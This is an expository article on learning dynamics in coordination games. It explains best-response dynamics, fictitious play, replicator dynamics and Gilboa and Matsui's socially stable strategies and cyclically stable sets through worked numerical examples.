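# Best-response dynamics, socially stable strategies and local interaction in coordination games

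## Coordination games and two ways one equilibrium can be better

In a coordination game, each person does best by choosing what the others choose. Examples include drivers deciding which side of the road to use and colleagues choosing a text editor when they need to open one another's files. Such games have several outcomes in which nobody has a reason to switch alone, and some of these outcomes can be much better than others. A whole office may keep using the worse editor for years because anyone who switched alone would be worse off.

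Since about 1990, game theorists have studied which outcome a large population reaches when its members follow simple learning rules instead of reasoning through the whole game. One such rule is to choose the best reply to what people are doing now, and the resulting process is called best-response dynamics. Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, built a theory of stability on this process. Two years later, Glenn Ellison showed that such learning can be far faster when people interact with only a few neighbours.

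Gilboa and Matsui assume a large population whose members are randomly matched to play the game once. They compare each small, anonymous member to a price-taker in a competitive market. A shopper decides whether to buy bread at the current price without considering how her purchase will affect it, and a member of this population likewise responds to how common each choice is and ignores her own effect on it. She has no reason to retaliate or build a reputation, because tomorrow's partner will be a stranger. She also has no reason to lead by example, because her choice barely changes what others observe. In a population of 101, each person faces 100 others, so one person's switch changes the share that the rest observe by one percentage point. In a population of a million, the effect is negligible.

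Such a person cares about her average payoff across everyone she might meet. Weidenholzer (2010) points out in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that this is the same as her average payoff in a round-robin tournament, where everybody plays everybody else.

### Two readings of Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. John Nash introduced it in his 1950 Princeton thesis, and towards the end he gave two quite different reasons to expect an equilibrium in practice. Neither appears in his other publications. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quote both in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a seminar held to mark Nash's Nobel award.

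In what Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium, players need not know the structure of the game or be good at complicated reasoning. They play repeatedly against randomly drawn opponents and learn from experience how well each strategy does. If each strategy has a stable frequency in the population, people who have learned the payoffs will use only the strategies with the highest ones, so the frequencies form an equilibrium. Nash assumed this stability. He did not show that the frequencies would become stable, or which equilibrium they would reach if they did.

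The other account, which Nash described as "rationalistic and idealizing", concerns a game that fully informed players play only once. A theory of what rational people will do in this game should make a unique prediction that the players can work out for themselves, and knowing the prediction should not tempt any of them to act against it. Such a prediction has to be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player who knew it would do something else.

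Many games have more than one equilibrium. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls this a serious problem for the rationalistic argument, which makes sense only if the theory singles out one equilibrium in each game. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, illustrates the problem with two workers on a team whose output depends on whoever works least. Bruce works hard because he expects everyone else to work hard, and Sheila takes it easy because she expects everyone else to take it easy. Both are rational, and each choice belongs to some equilibrium, but the two choices together do not form one. At least one of the two workers has a false belief about the rest of the team, and being rational does not correct it.

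Mailath considers the usual justifications for expecting equilibrium play. The workers could talk beforehand, but people often cannot meet, and those who do may fail to agree or may break their agreement. There might be an obvious way to play, but only some situations provide one. He finds learning the least problematic justification, which returns to Nash's idea of mass action. The learners in these models are naive. They do not consider that their own behaviour may affect what opponents do later, and they typically overlook that the opponents are adjusting too. Such naivety would be hard to believe in a small group, but it is a fair approximation in a large anonymous population, where a cleverer player has little to exploit.

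### The running game

In the following game, which we call the running game, two players each choose A or B. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 3 | 2 |
| B earns | 0 | 4 |

Let x be the share of the population that plays A. Someone who plays A meets another A-player with probability x and earns 3, and meets a B-player with probability 1 − x and earns 2, for an average of 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x. Someone who plays B earns an average of 4(1 − x) = 4 − 4x. So A is the better choice when 2 + x is greater than 4 − 4x, which happens when x is above 0.4, and B is better when x is below 0.4. The threshold of 0.4 is the critical mass, q*.

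Weidenholzer gives the formula for any game of this type. Write a for what A earns against A, c for what A earns against B, d for what B earns against A and b for what B earns against B. Then

q* = (b − c) / ((a − d) + (b − c)) = (4 − 2) / ((3 − 0) + (4 − 2)) = 0.4.

A person who plays B among A-players gives up a − d = 3, and a person who plays A among B-players gives up b − c = 2. Because the first loss is larger, A can be the better choice even when less than half the population plays it.

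The game has three equilibria. If everyone plays A, each earns 3 and a lone deviator would get 0. If everyone plays B, each earns 4 and a lone deviator would get 2. Both are strict equilibria, meaning that each player's strategy is her only best reply. In the third equilibrium, 40 percent of the population play A and 60 percent play B. Both strategies then earn 2.4, less than in either strict equilibrium.

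Nobody in the mixed population has a reason either to switch or to stay put. Gilboa and Matsui argue, using a similar game, that such an equilibrium is unlikely to last. If the share of A-players drifts up to 41 percent, A earns 2.41 and B earns 2.36, so people who notice will move to A, which widens the gap and draws in more of them. A drift down to 39 percent starts the opposite movement, because B then earns 2.44 and A earns 2.39. The mixed equilibrium therefore separates populations that move towards all-A from those that move towards all-B.

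### The better outcome and the safer choice

That leaves two serious candidates, each better than the other in some sense. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two senses in a 1988 book.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the running game, all-B is payoff-dominant because each player gets 4, compared with 3 at all-A and 2.4 at the mixed equilibrium. All-B is also the efficient equilibrium.

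Risk dominance concerns a player who does not know what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the better reply to an opponent who plays each strategy with probability one half. Against such an opponent A earns 2.5 and B earns 2, so all-A is risk-dominant. (A also has the better worst case here, 2 instead of 0, but the definition does not require this.) Since A is the better reply whenever its share exceeds q*, all-A is risk-dominant exactly when q* is below one half.

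A calculation rooted in Nash's theory of bargaining gives the same result. As Kuhn and colleagues describe it, the calculation multiplies the two players' losses from deviating from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for all-A and 2 × 2 = 4 for all-B.

How much better the efficient equilibrium is has little to do with the critical mass or with which equilibrium is risk-dominant. If we add 100 to both payoffs in the right-hand column, A earns 102 against a B-player and B earns 104. Each person now earns 104 in all-B and still earns 3 in all-A. But the critical mass is still 0.4 and all-A is still risk-dominant, because anyone who meets a B-player gets the extra 100, whatever she herself has chosen. Mailath's team game illustrates this with smaller numbers. High effort there earns 5 if the others work hard and 0 if they do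 not, while low effort earns 3 in either case. The payoffs differ from those of the running game, but the losses from being the odd one out are again 3 and 2, so high effort, like B, is the better choice only if the chance of meeting it is above 60 percent.

Payoff dominance compares a population in which everyone plays A with one in which everyone plays B. A single anonymous member never chooses between these populations, only her own strategy, taking everyone else's as given. This is the main reason to doubt that people who simply play best replies will reach the efficient outcome, even when the gain from doing so is very large.

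Theorists have disagreed about which criterion should take priority when the two conflict. Harsanyi and Selten at first put payoff dominance ahead, arguing that rational players "should not have any trouble coordinating their expectations" on an equilibrium they all prefer. Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. In the running game, B is the right choice for a player who can count on everyone else to reason as Harsanyi and Selten once supposed, but B has the higher expected payoff only if the player is more than 60 percent sure of meeting a B-player.

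*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a finer measure than risk dominance, which a strategy either satisfies or doesn't. A strategy is p-dominant if it is the unique best response whenever at least a share p of opponents play it. If a strategy is p-dominant for a low p, it is the best response even when few opponents play it. In the running game, A is p-dominant for every p above 0.4 and B for every p above 0.6. The thresholds themselves are excluded because the two strategies tie there, so neither is a unique best response. Risk dominance is the case where p is one half, which A satisfies and B does not.

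The measure is useful in games with more than two strategies, where the condition has to hold however the remaining opponents are divided among the other strategies. Suppose we add to the running game a third strategy, C, against which A earns 0 and B earns 10. In a population split evenly between A and C, A earns 1.5 and B earns 5, so A is no longer ½-dominant, even though the payoffs between A and B have not changed.

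### Why refinements leave both equilibria standing

From the 1970s onwards, game theorists tried to deal with multiple equilibria by using stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements, to rule out the implausible ones. The best known is probably Selten's trembling hand. It assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, and accepts an equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes as their probability goes to zero.

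Both all-A and all-B pass easily. If everyone means to play B but one choice in a hundred comes out as A, B still earns 3.96 on average and A only 2.01. B remains the best reply until slips reach 40 percent, and all-A can withstand slips of up to 60 percent. Every strict equilibrium has some margin like this, because each player strictly prefers her strategy to the alternatives, and a small enough disturbance cannot overturn a strict preference.

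Other refinements use the order of moves. Backward induction removes equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out, and forward induction treats a player's earlier moves as evidence of what she intends to do later. In the running example both players move once, simultaneously, so neither principle applies. Mailath notes that neither can distinguish between strict equilibria, and Weidenholzer makes the more general point that no refinement can discard a strict equilibrium.

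One way round this still relies on reasoning but changes what the players know. Shin and colleagues study games without common knowledge, in which there is doubt somewhere in the chain of what each player knows about what the others know. They show that an equilibrium is the only one to survive if its p-dominance is below the "belief potential", a number that depends on how information is spread among the players. All-A meets that condition more easily than all-B. The result is strong, but it requires players to follow long chains of beliefs about beliefs, which is a lot to expect of the people in Nash's mass action.

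In coordination games, selecting an equilibrium requires a theory of how behaviour adjusts. Even a crude theory gives some answer. Under any rule by which the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common, a population that starts with more than 40 percent A-players ends up all playing A, and one that starts with fewer ends up all playing B. If every starting share were equally likely, the population would reach all-A 60 percent of the time. Mailath considers this dependence on history an attractive feature of learning models, and it fits what we see in technical standards and rules of the road.

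But this answer depends on the starting point, which the theory doesn't explain, and it may not hold if people learn in other ways. They might look ahead, copy whoever is doing well, or see only a few others. They might also make occasional mistakes. Enough simultaneous mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to the other's, though in a large population this can take a very long time. So from which starting points, under which learning rule, and how quickly does a population reach all-B?

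## Best-response dynamics: how the population moves

In *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, Gilboa and Matsui make three further assumptions about their small, anonymous players, who have no reason to think about retaliation. Change is gradual, because in a short period only a small proportion of people notice what others are doing and adjust. Those who adjust are myopic, meaning they choose a best response to current behaviour without considering how it will change. Finally, nobody can tell exactly how a whole society is behaving, so people respond to a state that may differ slightly from the true one.

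The assumption about imperfect observation matters near the critical mass. If 41 percent of the population play A in the running game, someone who estimates the share at 39 percent will choose B, although A earns slightly more. Further from the critical mass, a small error doesn't change anyone's choice. The movement is easiest to follow in the unperturbed process, where everyone observes the state exactly. Gilboa and Matsui's notions of stability then reintroduce the errors.

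### The equation of motion

Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, describe the process in terms of individual behavior. In every short interval of time, a small fraction of people can revise their strategy. They know the current distribution of play and adopt a best reply to it, while everyone else keeps their current strategy.

Let x again be the share of A-players, and choose the unit of time so that a fraction dt of the population revises in a short interval dt. Suppose A is currently the best response. Everyone who revises then ends up with A, but a share x of them played it already, so only the remaining 1 − x actually change. The share of A-players therefore rises by (1 − x)dt. If B is the best response, the revisers who had been playing A abandon it, and the share falls by x dt. Counting the best response as 1 when it is A and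 as 0 when it is B, one formula covers both cases:

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x.

BR(x) is the set of best responses to x, and the symbol ∈ means "is one of". The formula uses a set because best responses can tie. At x = 0.4 both strategies earn 2.4, so the people revising at that moment may split between them in any proportion. BR(0.4) is therefore the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the rate of change can be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. Mathematicians call such a formula a differential inclusion rather than a differential equation, which gives a single rate of change at every point.

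The rate also jumps at the critical mass, because people who revise choose the better strategy however small its advantage. The share of A-players grows at a rate of about 0.6 just above 0.4 and shrinks at a rate of about 0.4 just below it, although the payoffs of A and B are almost equal on both sides.

### Paths in the running game

When x, the share of A-players, is above the critical mass, the share of B-players decays exponentially, at a rate equal to its own size. A population that starts at x(0) then follows x(t) = 1 − (1 − x(0))e^(−t), so the path from 0.5 is 1 − 0.5e^(−t). Below the critical mass, the share of A-players decays in the same way, so the path from 0.3 is 0.3e^(−t).

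| Time | Share of A, starting from 0.5 | Share of A, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 93% | 4% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 1.5% |

One unit of time is the average time a person waits between chances to revise their strategy. If people revise about once a month, either population is nearly uniform within about three months.

A population at exactly 0.4 can stay there forever, or leave in either direction after any length of time. If it leaves upwards at time T, it follows 1 − 0.6e^(−(t−T)), and if it leaves downwards, it follows 0.4e^(−(t−T)). Balkenborg and colleagues propose a refined process that removes some superfluous paths by letting people choose only strategies that are the unique best reply at some nearby population state. It removes none of the paths here, because A is the unique best reply just above 0.4 and B is the unique best reply just below.

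The path from every other starting point is unique, so the starting point alone determines where it ends. All-B, the efficient equilibrium, has the smaller basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it.

The average payoff can fall as the population moves. If half the population plays A at the start, the average is 2.25. It drops to 2.2 by the time 60 percent play A, and only then climbs towards 3. Each person who switches to A does better given what the others are doing, but she doesn't take into account that her switch lowers the payoff of every B-player who meets her by 4 and raises that of every A-player who meets her by only 1.

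### Fictitious play: the same path on a slower clock

Gilboa and Matsui's process is related to an older one, fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950. In fictitious play, two players play a game repeatedly, and each chooses a best response to the frequencies of the other's past choices.

Suppose both players of the running game have seen five A's in ten rounds. A is the best response to an even record, so both choose A from round eleven on. The recorded share of A rises slowly toward 100 percent because all rounds count equally. It is 75 percent after 20 rounds and reaches 97.5 percent only after 200.

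In continuous time, the record of past play follows the same differential inclusion as the population, except that the right-hand side is divided by t. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) describes how both processes therefore trace the same orbits, but fictitious play moves along them exponentially more slowly. Fictitious play takes a time of about e^s to cover the distance that best-response dynamics covers in time s.

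Matsui (2019), in *Best Response Dynamics*, notes that fictitious play and best-response dynamics have identical mathematical definitions but very different set-ups. Fictitious play has a few players who respond to the average of past play, while best-response dynamics has a continuum of people who respond to current play. In the example above, the two players coordinate on A from round eleven, and only their records of past play keep changing. In the population, x describes what people are currently doing, so half of them still play B at x = 0.5.

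### Replicator dynamics: gradual imitation

Replicator dynamics, another common model, comes from evolutionary biology. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Economists often read this as imitation, since a strategy spreads faster when more people already use it and when it earns more. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) survey it alongside the other two processes in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*.

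In the running game A earns 2 + x and B earns 4 − 4x, so the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 2).

The right-hand side is positive above 0.4 and negative below it, so the basins are the same as under best-response dynamics and only the speed differs. At x = 0.41 the payoff gap is still tiny, so the replicator rate is 0.012, compared with 0.59 under best-response dynamics. The replicator process also stops at x = 0 and x = 1 in every game, even when the missing strategy would earn more, because nobody is playing that strategy for others to imitate.

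In larger games, best responders and imitators can follow different paths. Balkenborg and colleagues start from matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match, the other wants them to differ, and the winner gets 4. They add a third strategy that earns a small amount, say 0.1, against either of the original two. Mixing heads and tails equally always does better than this strategy, so best responders never adopt it, and under best-response dynamics it dies out from any starting point. Imitators may still adopt it. When nearly everyone on both sides plays heads, players who want a mismatch earn close to nothing, so the third strategy earns more than their average and its share grows for a while.

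### Games in which the process settles

With one population and two strategies, convergence is easy to prove because the state moves along a line in a direction that depends only on its position, so it cannot cycle. For two separate players with two strategies each, Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges if the payoffs satisfy a condition that excludes degenerate cases, according to *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024). Berger showed in 2005 that only one of the two players needs to be limited to two strategies.

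Convergence also holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Robinson's theorem of 1951, which *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) restates, covers every such game, every starting point and every way of breaking ties. It guarantees that the players' records approach the set of equilibria, but not that they settle on a single equilibrium. Harris later found a short argument for continuous time that tracks the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best replies. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (2023) reports that this total shrinks in proportion to e^(−t) under best-response dynamics. Under fictitious play, which runs on a slower time scale, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

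The guarantee is narrower for games with strategic complements, where a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, list these among the games without best-reply cycles, so two players who take turns and always choose a best reply must eventually stop changing strategies. This alone does not show whether the continuous process converges, because that process also passes through mixtures of strategies.

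The running game is a potential game. Such a game has a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential. Whenever one player changes strategy, the potential changes by the same amount as her payoff, or by a fixed positive multiple of it. In the running game, the potential is 3 when both play A, 2 when both play B, and 0 when they differ. For instance, someone who faces a B-player gains 2 by switching from A to B, and the potential rises from 0 to 2.

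Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, give the standard argument that players who take turns end up at a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. Every improving move raises the potential, and a finite game has only finitely many combinations of choices, so the improving moves must eventually stop. They can stop only where no player can improve alone, which makes the stopping point an equilibrium.

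In a population where a share x plays A, the average potential of a random match is 3x² + 2(1 − x)². It is lowest at the critical mass, x = 0.4, and rises on both sides, to 3 when everyone plays A and to 2 when everyone plays B. The population moves toward higher potential on whichever side it starts, so it may well end at the lower peak. All-A is the higher peak because the potential reflects only what people gain by switching, not how much they earn at each equilibrium.

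Mixed equilibria complicate the argument in continuous time. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) explain in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* that a path can reach one in finite time, stay there for any length of time and then leave. They prove, however, that in almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, the process converges to a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate. Their proof shows that a path which approaches a mixed equilibrium must reach it in finite time. The process cannot map a set of positive volume into one of zero volume in finite time, so the set of starting points that lead to a mixed equilibrium must have zero volume.

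The running game illustrates this if the players come from separate populations, say buyers and sellers who meet only each other. Suppose 10 percent of buyers and 60 percent of sellers play A. Buyers then move towards A and sellers towards B, and after about 0.41 units of time, 40 percent of each group plays A. Everyone is then indifferent, and play can stay mixed. But if 61 percent of sellers had started with A, both groups would have ended at all-A, and with 59 percent both would have ended at all-B.

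*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that in a game close to a potential game, best-response play reaches a set of approximate equilibria whose size depends on how close the game is. Such convergence is not guaranteed for games in general. In the early 1960s, Lloyd Shapley constructed a game in which fictitious play cycles without reaching equilibrium.

### Best responses in randomly drawn games

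To find out how common convergence is, researchers draw payoffs at random and calculate how often best-response play reaches a pure equilibrium. They usually study a few players who take turns, each choosing one strategy at a time, so the results apply to large populations only indirectly. Some evidence suggests that the results carry over. Pangallo and colleagues simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and replicator dynamics, in 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player. The share of best-response cycles in a game predicted fairly well how often each rule failed to converge.

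For two-player games with independent random payoffs, *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/m) when each player has a large number m of strategies. That is 18 percent for 100 strategies and 6 percent for 1,000. About 63 percent of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so in many games play gets caught in a cycle although an equilibrium exists.

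With more than two players, convergence depends heavily on the order in which they move. Heinrich and colleagues prove that under a fixed rotation the chance of convergence goes to zero as games get larger. If the next player is instead chosen at random, best-response play almost always finds a pure equilibrium when there is one, because a random order lets the players escape cycles that a rotation would repeat forever. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) prove this for many players with two strategies each in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*. Heinrich and colleagues rely on simulations for larger numbers of strategies.

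Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, have since studied a variant in which players sometimes keep their current strategy instead of revising it. They proved that, among games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction in which this process fails to reach one shrinks to zero as the number of players grows, however many strategies there are. With three players and very many strategies, that fraction is at most about 1.3 percent.

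Common interests also make two players more likely to reach a pure equilibrium. Mimun and colleagues give both players the same payoff in each cell of the table with probability p, and independent payoffs otherwise. As the number of strategies grows, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium goes to zero if p is zero, but to one if p has any fixed positive value, even 0.01. When all payoffs are common, the players need only about 1.7 moves on average. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calculate that a common-interest game with 100 strategies per player has about 50 pure equilibria on average, compared with one when payoffs are independent. Opposed interests have the reverse effect. With ten strategies per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, Pangallo and colleagues found that only 2.7 percent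 of games had no best-reply cycle.

Two players who always move at the same time can fail to coordinate even when they have common interests. In the running game, if one starts with A and the other with B, each switches to match the other, so they mismatch again in every round. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that such cycling is the typical outcome in two-player potential games with many strategies. Their simulations with three or more players usually reached an equilibrium. The assumption that only a few people revise at any moment can therefore affect whether play reaches an equilibrium.

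The equilibrium that players reach may not be a good one. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) rank the equilibria of large random potential games by their potential and find that those at the top have basins about 2.7 times as large, on average, as those at the bottom. If the players' payoffs are identical, the potential can be the shared payoff, so better equilibria tend to attract more starting points. In the running game, the equilibrium with the higher potential also has the larger basin, but that equilibrium is all-A.

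## Socially stable strategies and cyclically stable sets

If everyone observes the state exactly, a population with 40 percent A-players can stay there forever, and so can one in which everyone plays B. Few people would expect both to last equally long. Gilboa and Matsui distinguish such cases by letting people misjudge the state slightly and examining where the population could then go.

### Where slightly mistaken best responses can lead

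Their first definition concerns a single path. Choose a number ε above zero as the largest error anyone can make about the current state. A state g is ε-accessible from a state f if a continuous path leads from f to g and, at every moment, the population moves straight towards a best response to some state within distance ε of the current one. With p(t) for the population's position, and t running from 0 to 1, the path satisfies

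dp/dt = α(h(t) − p(t)), with p(0) = f and p(1) = g,

where h(t) is a best response, or a mixture of best responses, to states within ε of p(t). The constant α determines how long the path lasts. If one unit of time is again the average wait between revisions, a path with α = 3 takes three units. Gilboa and Matsui also allow α to be zero, so that every state is ε-accessible from itself.

Suppose people in the running example can misjudge the share of A-players by up to two percentage points. Between 38 and 42 percent, they may then choose either strategy, so a population that starts at 41 percent can drift below 38 percent and continue towards all-B.

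The errors also matter because a population often approaches a state forever without reaching it. If some strategies are equally good only at that state, people who observe the population exactly will never be indifferent between them, while people who cannot tell 0.1 percent from zero will behave as if the population had already reached it.

The second definition does not depend on an arbitrary error size. A state g is accessible from f if, however small the permitted error ε, an ε-accessible path leads from f to states arbitrarily close to g. With a fixed error of 45 percentage points, a population at all-B could move to all-A, because people might see 45 percent A-players where there are none, but with an error of 30 points it could not. Letting ε shrink to zero leaves only the moves that are possible with arbitrarily small errors. From 41 percent A-players, for example, the share of A-players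 can then only rise.

The words "as close as we like" are necessary because best-response paths slow down near their destination. In a population that starts at 50 percent, the share of A-players keeps rising but always stays below one. If the definition required the path to reach all-A exactly, all-A would not be accessible from 50 percent, even though the population converges to it.

### From accessible states to stable sets

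A nonempty set of states is cyclically stable if no state outside the set is accessible from any state inside it, and all the states inside are accessible from one another. If the set contains only one state, Gilboa and Matsui call that state a socially stable strategy.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, a population with 70 percent A-players would count as stable, because every state is accessible from itself. Without the second, the set of all possible states would always qualify, because nothing lies outside it.

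In the running game we can simply list what is accessible from each share x of A-players:

| Starting share of A | Accessible shares of A |
|---|---|
| x below 0.4 | from 0 up to x |
| x = 0.4 | from 0 to 1 |
| x above 0.4 | from x up to 1 |

From either all-A or all-B, the only accessible state is the starting state itself, so both are socially stable strategies. The mixed equilibrium is not, because the population can leave it in either direction and cannot return. No other cyclically stable set exists, because from every other state the population can move towards all-A or all-B and then cannot return.

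Social stability therefore rules out the equilibrium that looked least plausible to begin with and keeps the other two. It doesn't favour the efficient one, since adding 100 to what everyone earns against a B-player would leave the table unchanged. It doesn't favour the safer one either. People at all-B would switch only if they misjudged the share of A-players by at least 40 percentage points, and people at all-A only if they misjudged it by at least 60, but an error that shrinks to zero eventually falls below both margins. In models with rare mistakes, by contrast, the difference between 40 and 60 affects which equilibrium is selected.

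The name "cyclically stable" comes from picturing a population that circles within the set. Gilboa and Matsui imagine people who have long searched for better strategies and know almost exactly what others do. Their behaviour may keep changing, but it never leaves the set. When strategies tie, the population can also drift back and forth along a continuum of states, which is less regular than a cycle.

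### Why every game has a cyclically stable set

Gilboa and Matsui prove that every finite game has at least one cyclically stable set. For each state f, their proof considers the set R(f) of all states accessible from f.

The first is that R(f) is closed: if a sequence of states accessible from f converges to a state g, then g is accessible too. To show this, choose a path from f that ends within distance 1 of the first state in the sequence, with errors below 1, then a path from f that ends within ½ of the second state, with errors below ½, and so on. The end points of these paths converge to g and the errors shrink to zero, so g is accessible from f by definition.

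The second fact is that accessibility is transitive. Suppose g is accessible from f, and a third state k is accessible from g. The population may only get close to g, so it cannot simply continue along the path from g to k. But it can shadow that path, starting from its own position and always heading for the same target as a population that really did start at g. If p is the position on the original path and q the position on the shadow path, both move towards the same h, so

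d(p − q)/dt = α(h − p) − α(h − q) = −α(p − q).

The gap between the original path and the shadow path never grows, so if it starts below δ, it stays below δ. A best response to a state within δ of the original path is then a best response to a state within 2δ of the shadow path. The population therefore ends close to k with errors that are still as small as we like. This step would fail if people observed the state exactly, because the choices on the shadow path would then be best responses only on the original path.

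It follows that if f′ is accessible from f, then R(f′) lies inside R(f). Consider a family of these sets in which, for any two, one lies inside the other. Because the sets are closed and bounded, at least one state belongs to all of them, and everything accessible from that state also lies inside them all. By Zorn's lemma, there is therefore a set R* among the R(f) that has no other R(f) strictly inside it.

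This minimal set, R*, is cyclically stable. For any state f in R*, R(f) lies within R*, so no state outside R* is accessible from f. Since R* is minimal, R(f) cannot be smaller than R*, so every state in R* is accessible from f. In the running game, we start with intervals such as [0.5, 1] and [0.9, 1], which shrink until only all-A is left.

A similar argument shows that from every state at least one cyclically stable set is accessible. Sometimes several are. For example, both all-A and all-B are accessible from the critical mass. This result is weaker than convergence because it shows only that a suitable path exists, and people who are indifferent may follow a different one.

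### Socially stable strategies and Nash equilibrium

Every socially stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a state is not a Nash equilibrium. Then a positive share of people use a strategy that is not a best response to that state or to any state sufficiently close to it. While the population stays nearby, nobody who revises picks that strategy, so its share falls at a rate that stays above some positive bound. The population must therefore eventually move at least some fixed distance away. This makes another state accessible, so the original state is not socially stable.

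Every strict equilibrium is socially stable. Each player's equilibrium strategy is strictly better than her alternatives, so it remains her best response under small misperceptions, just as it does under small trembles. Everyone who revises therefore chooses what she was already playing, and the population's play does not change.

An equilibrium can also be socially stable without being strict. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both sides play heads half the time and everyone is indifferent, so the equilibrium is not strict. Suppose one population wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, and that the matchers start evenly split while all the mismatchers play heads. Matchers then move towards heads and mismatchers towards tails. When the mismatchers reach an even split, the matchers are 25 percentage points from an even split. When the matchers return to an even split, the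 mismatchers are 17 points away on the other side. The next distances are 12.5 and 10 points, so the two populations spiral in towards the equilibrium.

Small errors can push such a population slightly off the equilibrium, but further out the movement back toward the equilibrium outweighs them. As the errors shrink, the region they can reach shrinks to the equilibrium alone. In the running game, however, an error at the mixed equilibrium starts a movement that carries the population further away.

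### A game whose only equilibrium is unstable

Gilboa and Matsui's most striking example has one population and three strategies, L, C and R.

| | against L | against C | against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L earns | 2 | 1.2 | −1 |
| C earns | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| R earns | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Without C this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which R does better than L whatever the other person does, though both would earn more if both played L than if both played R. With C, R is the best response to L, C to R, and L to C. In the only equilibrium, 25 percent of people play L, 50 percent play C and 25 percent play R, and all three strategies earn 0.85.

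A population that starts anywhere else ends up cycling around a triangle of states. The next table gives the triangle's three corners as shares of L, C and R, in that order.

| Corner | L earns | C earns | R earns | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | R |
| (0.16, 0.2, 0.64) | −0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 | C |
| (0.04, 0.8, 0.16) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.28 | L |

At each corner, the strategy people have been choosing ties with the one they are about to choose. From the first corner they move towards R, so the shares of L and C shrink in the same proportion. Multiplying both by 0.4 gives the second corner, where 0.16 play L, 0.2 play C and 0.64 play R. From there people move towards C, and multiplying the shares of L and R by 0.25 gives 0.04 and 0.16, which leaves 0.8 for C. They then move towards L, and multiplying the shares of C and R by 0.625 gives 0.5 and 0.1,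 which returns the population to the first corner.

We should also check that the best response doesn't change partway along a side. Payoff differences change linearly along each side, so checking the corners is enough. On the first side, R leads C by 0.3 at the start and ties with it at the end, while it ties with L at the start and leads it by 0.6 at the end. R is therefore the best response all the way between the corners. The other two sides work in the same way. The sides take about 0.92, 1.39 and 0.47 units of time, so a full lap takes about 2.77.

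A population that starts off the triangle moves toward it, unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. People stop choosing L and start choosing R whenever the share of C falls to 50 percent. If 26 percent play L at one such moment, which is close to the equilibrium, then 33 percent do so one lap later, 39.2 percent after two laps and 39.9 percent after three. If 50 percent play L at such a moment, 40.4 percent do so one lap later. Each lap multiplies the population's distance from the equilibrium by about 16 when it is very close to the equilibrium, and divides its distance from the triangle by about 16 when it is very close to the triangle.

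Small errors turn the triangle into a narrow band, because near a corner people may choose either of the two strategies that almost tie there. The band shrinks to the triangle as the errors go to zero, so the triangle is a cyclically stable set. The triangle is accessible from the game's only Nash equilibrium, where everyone is indifferent and any small disturbance makes the population spiral outwards. The population cannot return, so this equilibrium is not in any cyclically stable set.

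People earn about 0.71 on average over one cycle, compared with 0.85 at the equilibrium, even though each of them chooses a best response whenever she revises her strategy.

### What the example implies for Nash equilibrium

Gilboa and Matsui regard this as a criticism of Nash equilibrium, not a flaw in their concept. They argue that if one finds the process reasonable, Nash equilibrium may be the wrong tool for studying how economic behaviour evolves in large populations.

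Later work gives this view considerable support. Balkenborg and colleagues cite results by Hofbauer and Swinkels and by Hart and Mas-Colell on a class of games with a single, mixed equilibrium. Under any reasonable deterministic process in continuous time, that equilibrium is not stable in at least one of these games, so the problem is not limited to best-response dynamics. Balkenborg and colleagues conclude that we have to accept sets of states as the outcome of evolution in some games, and that these sets may still be small enough to be useful.

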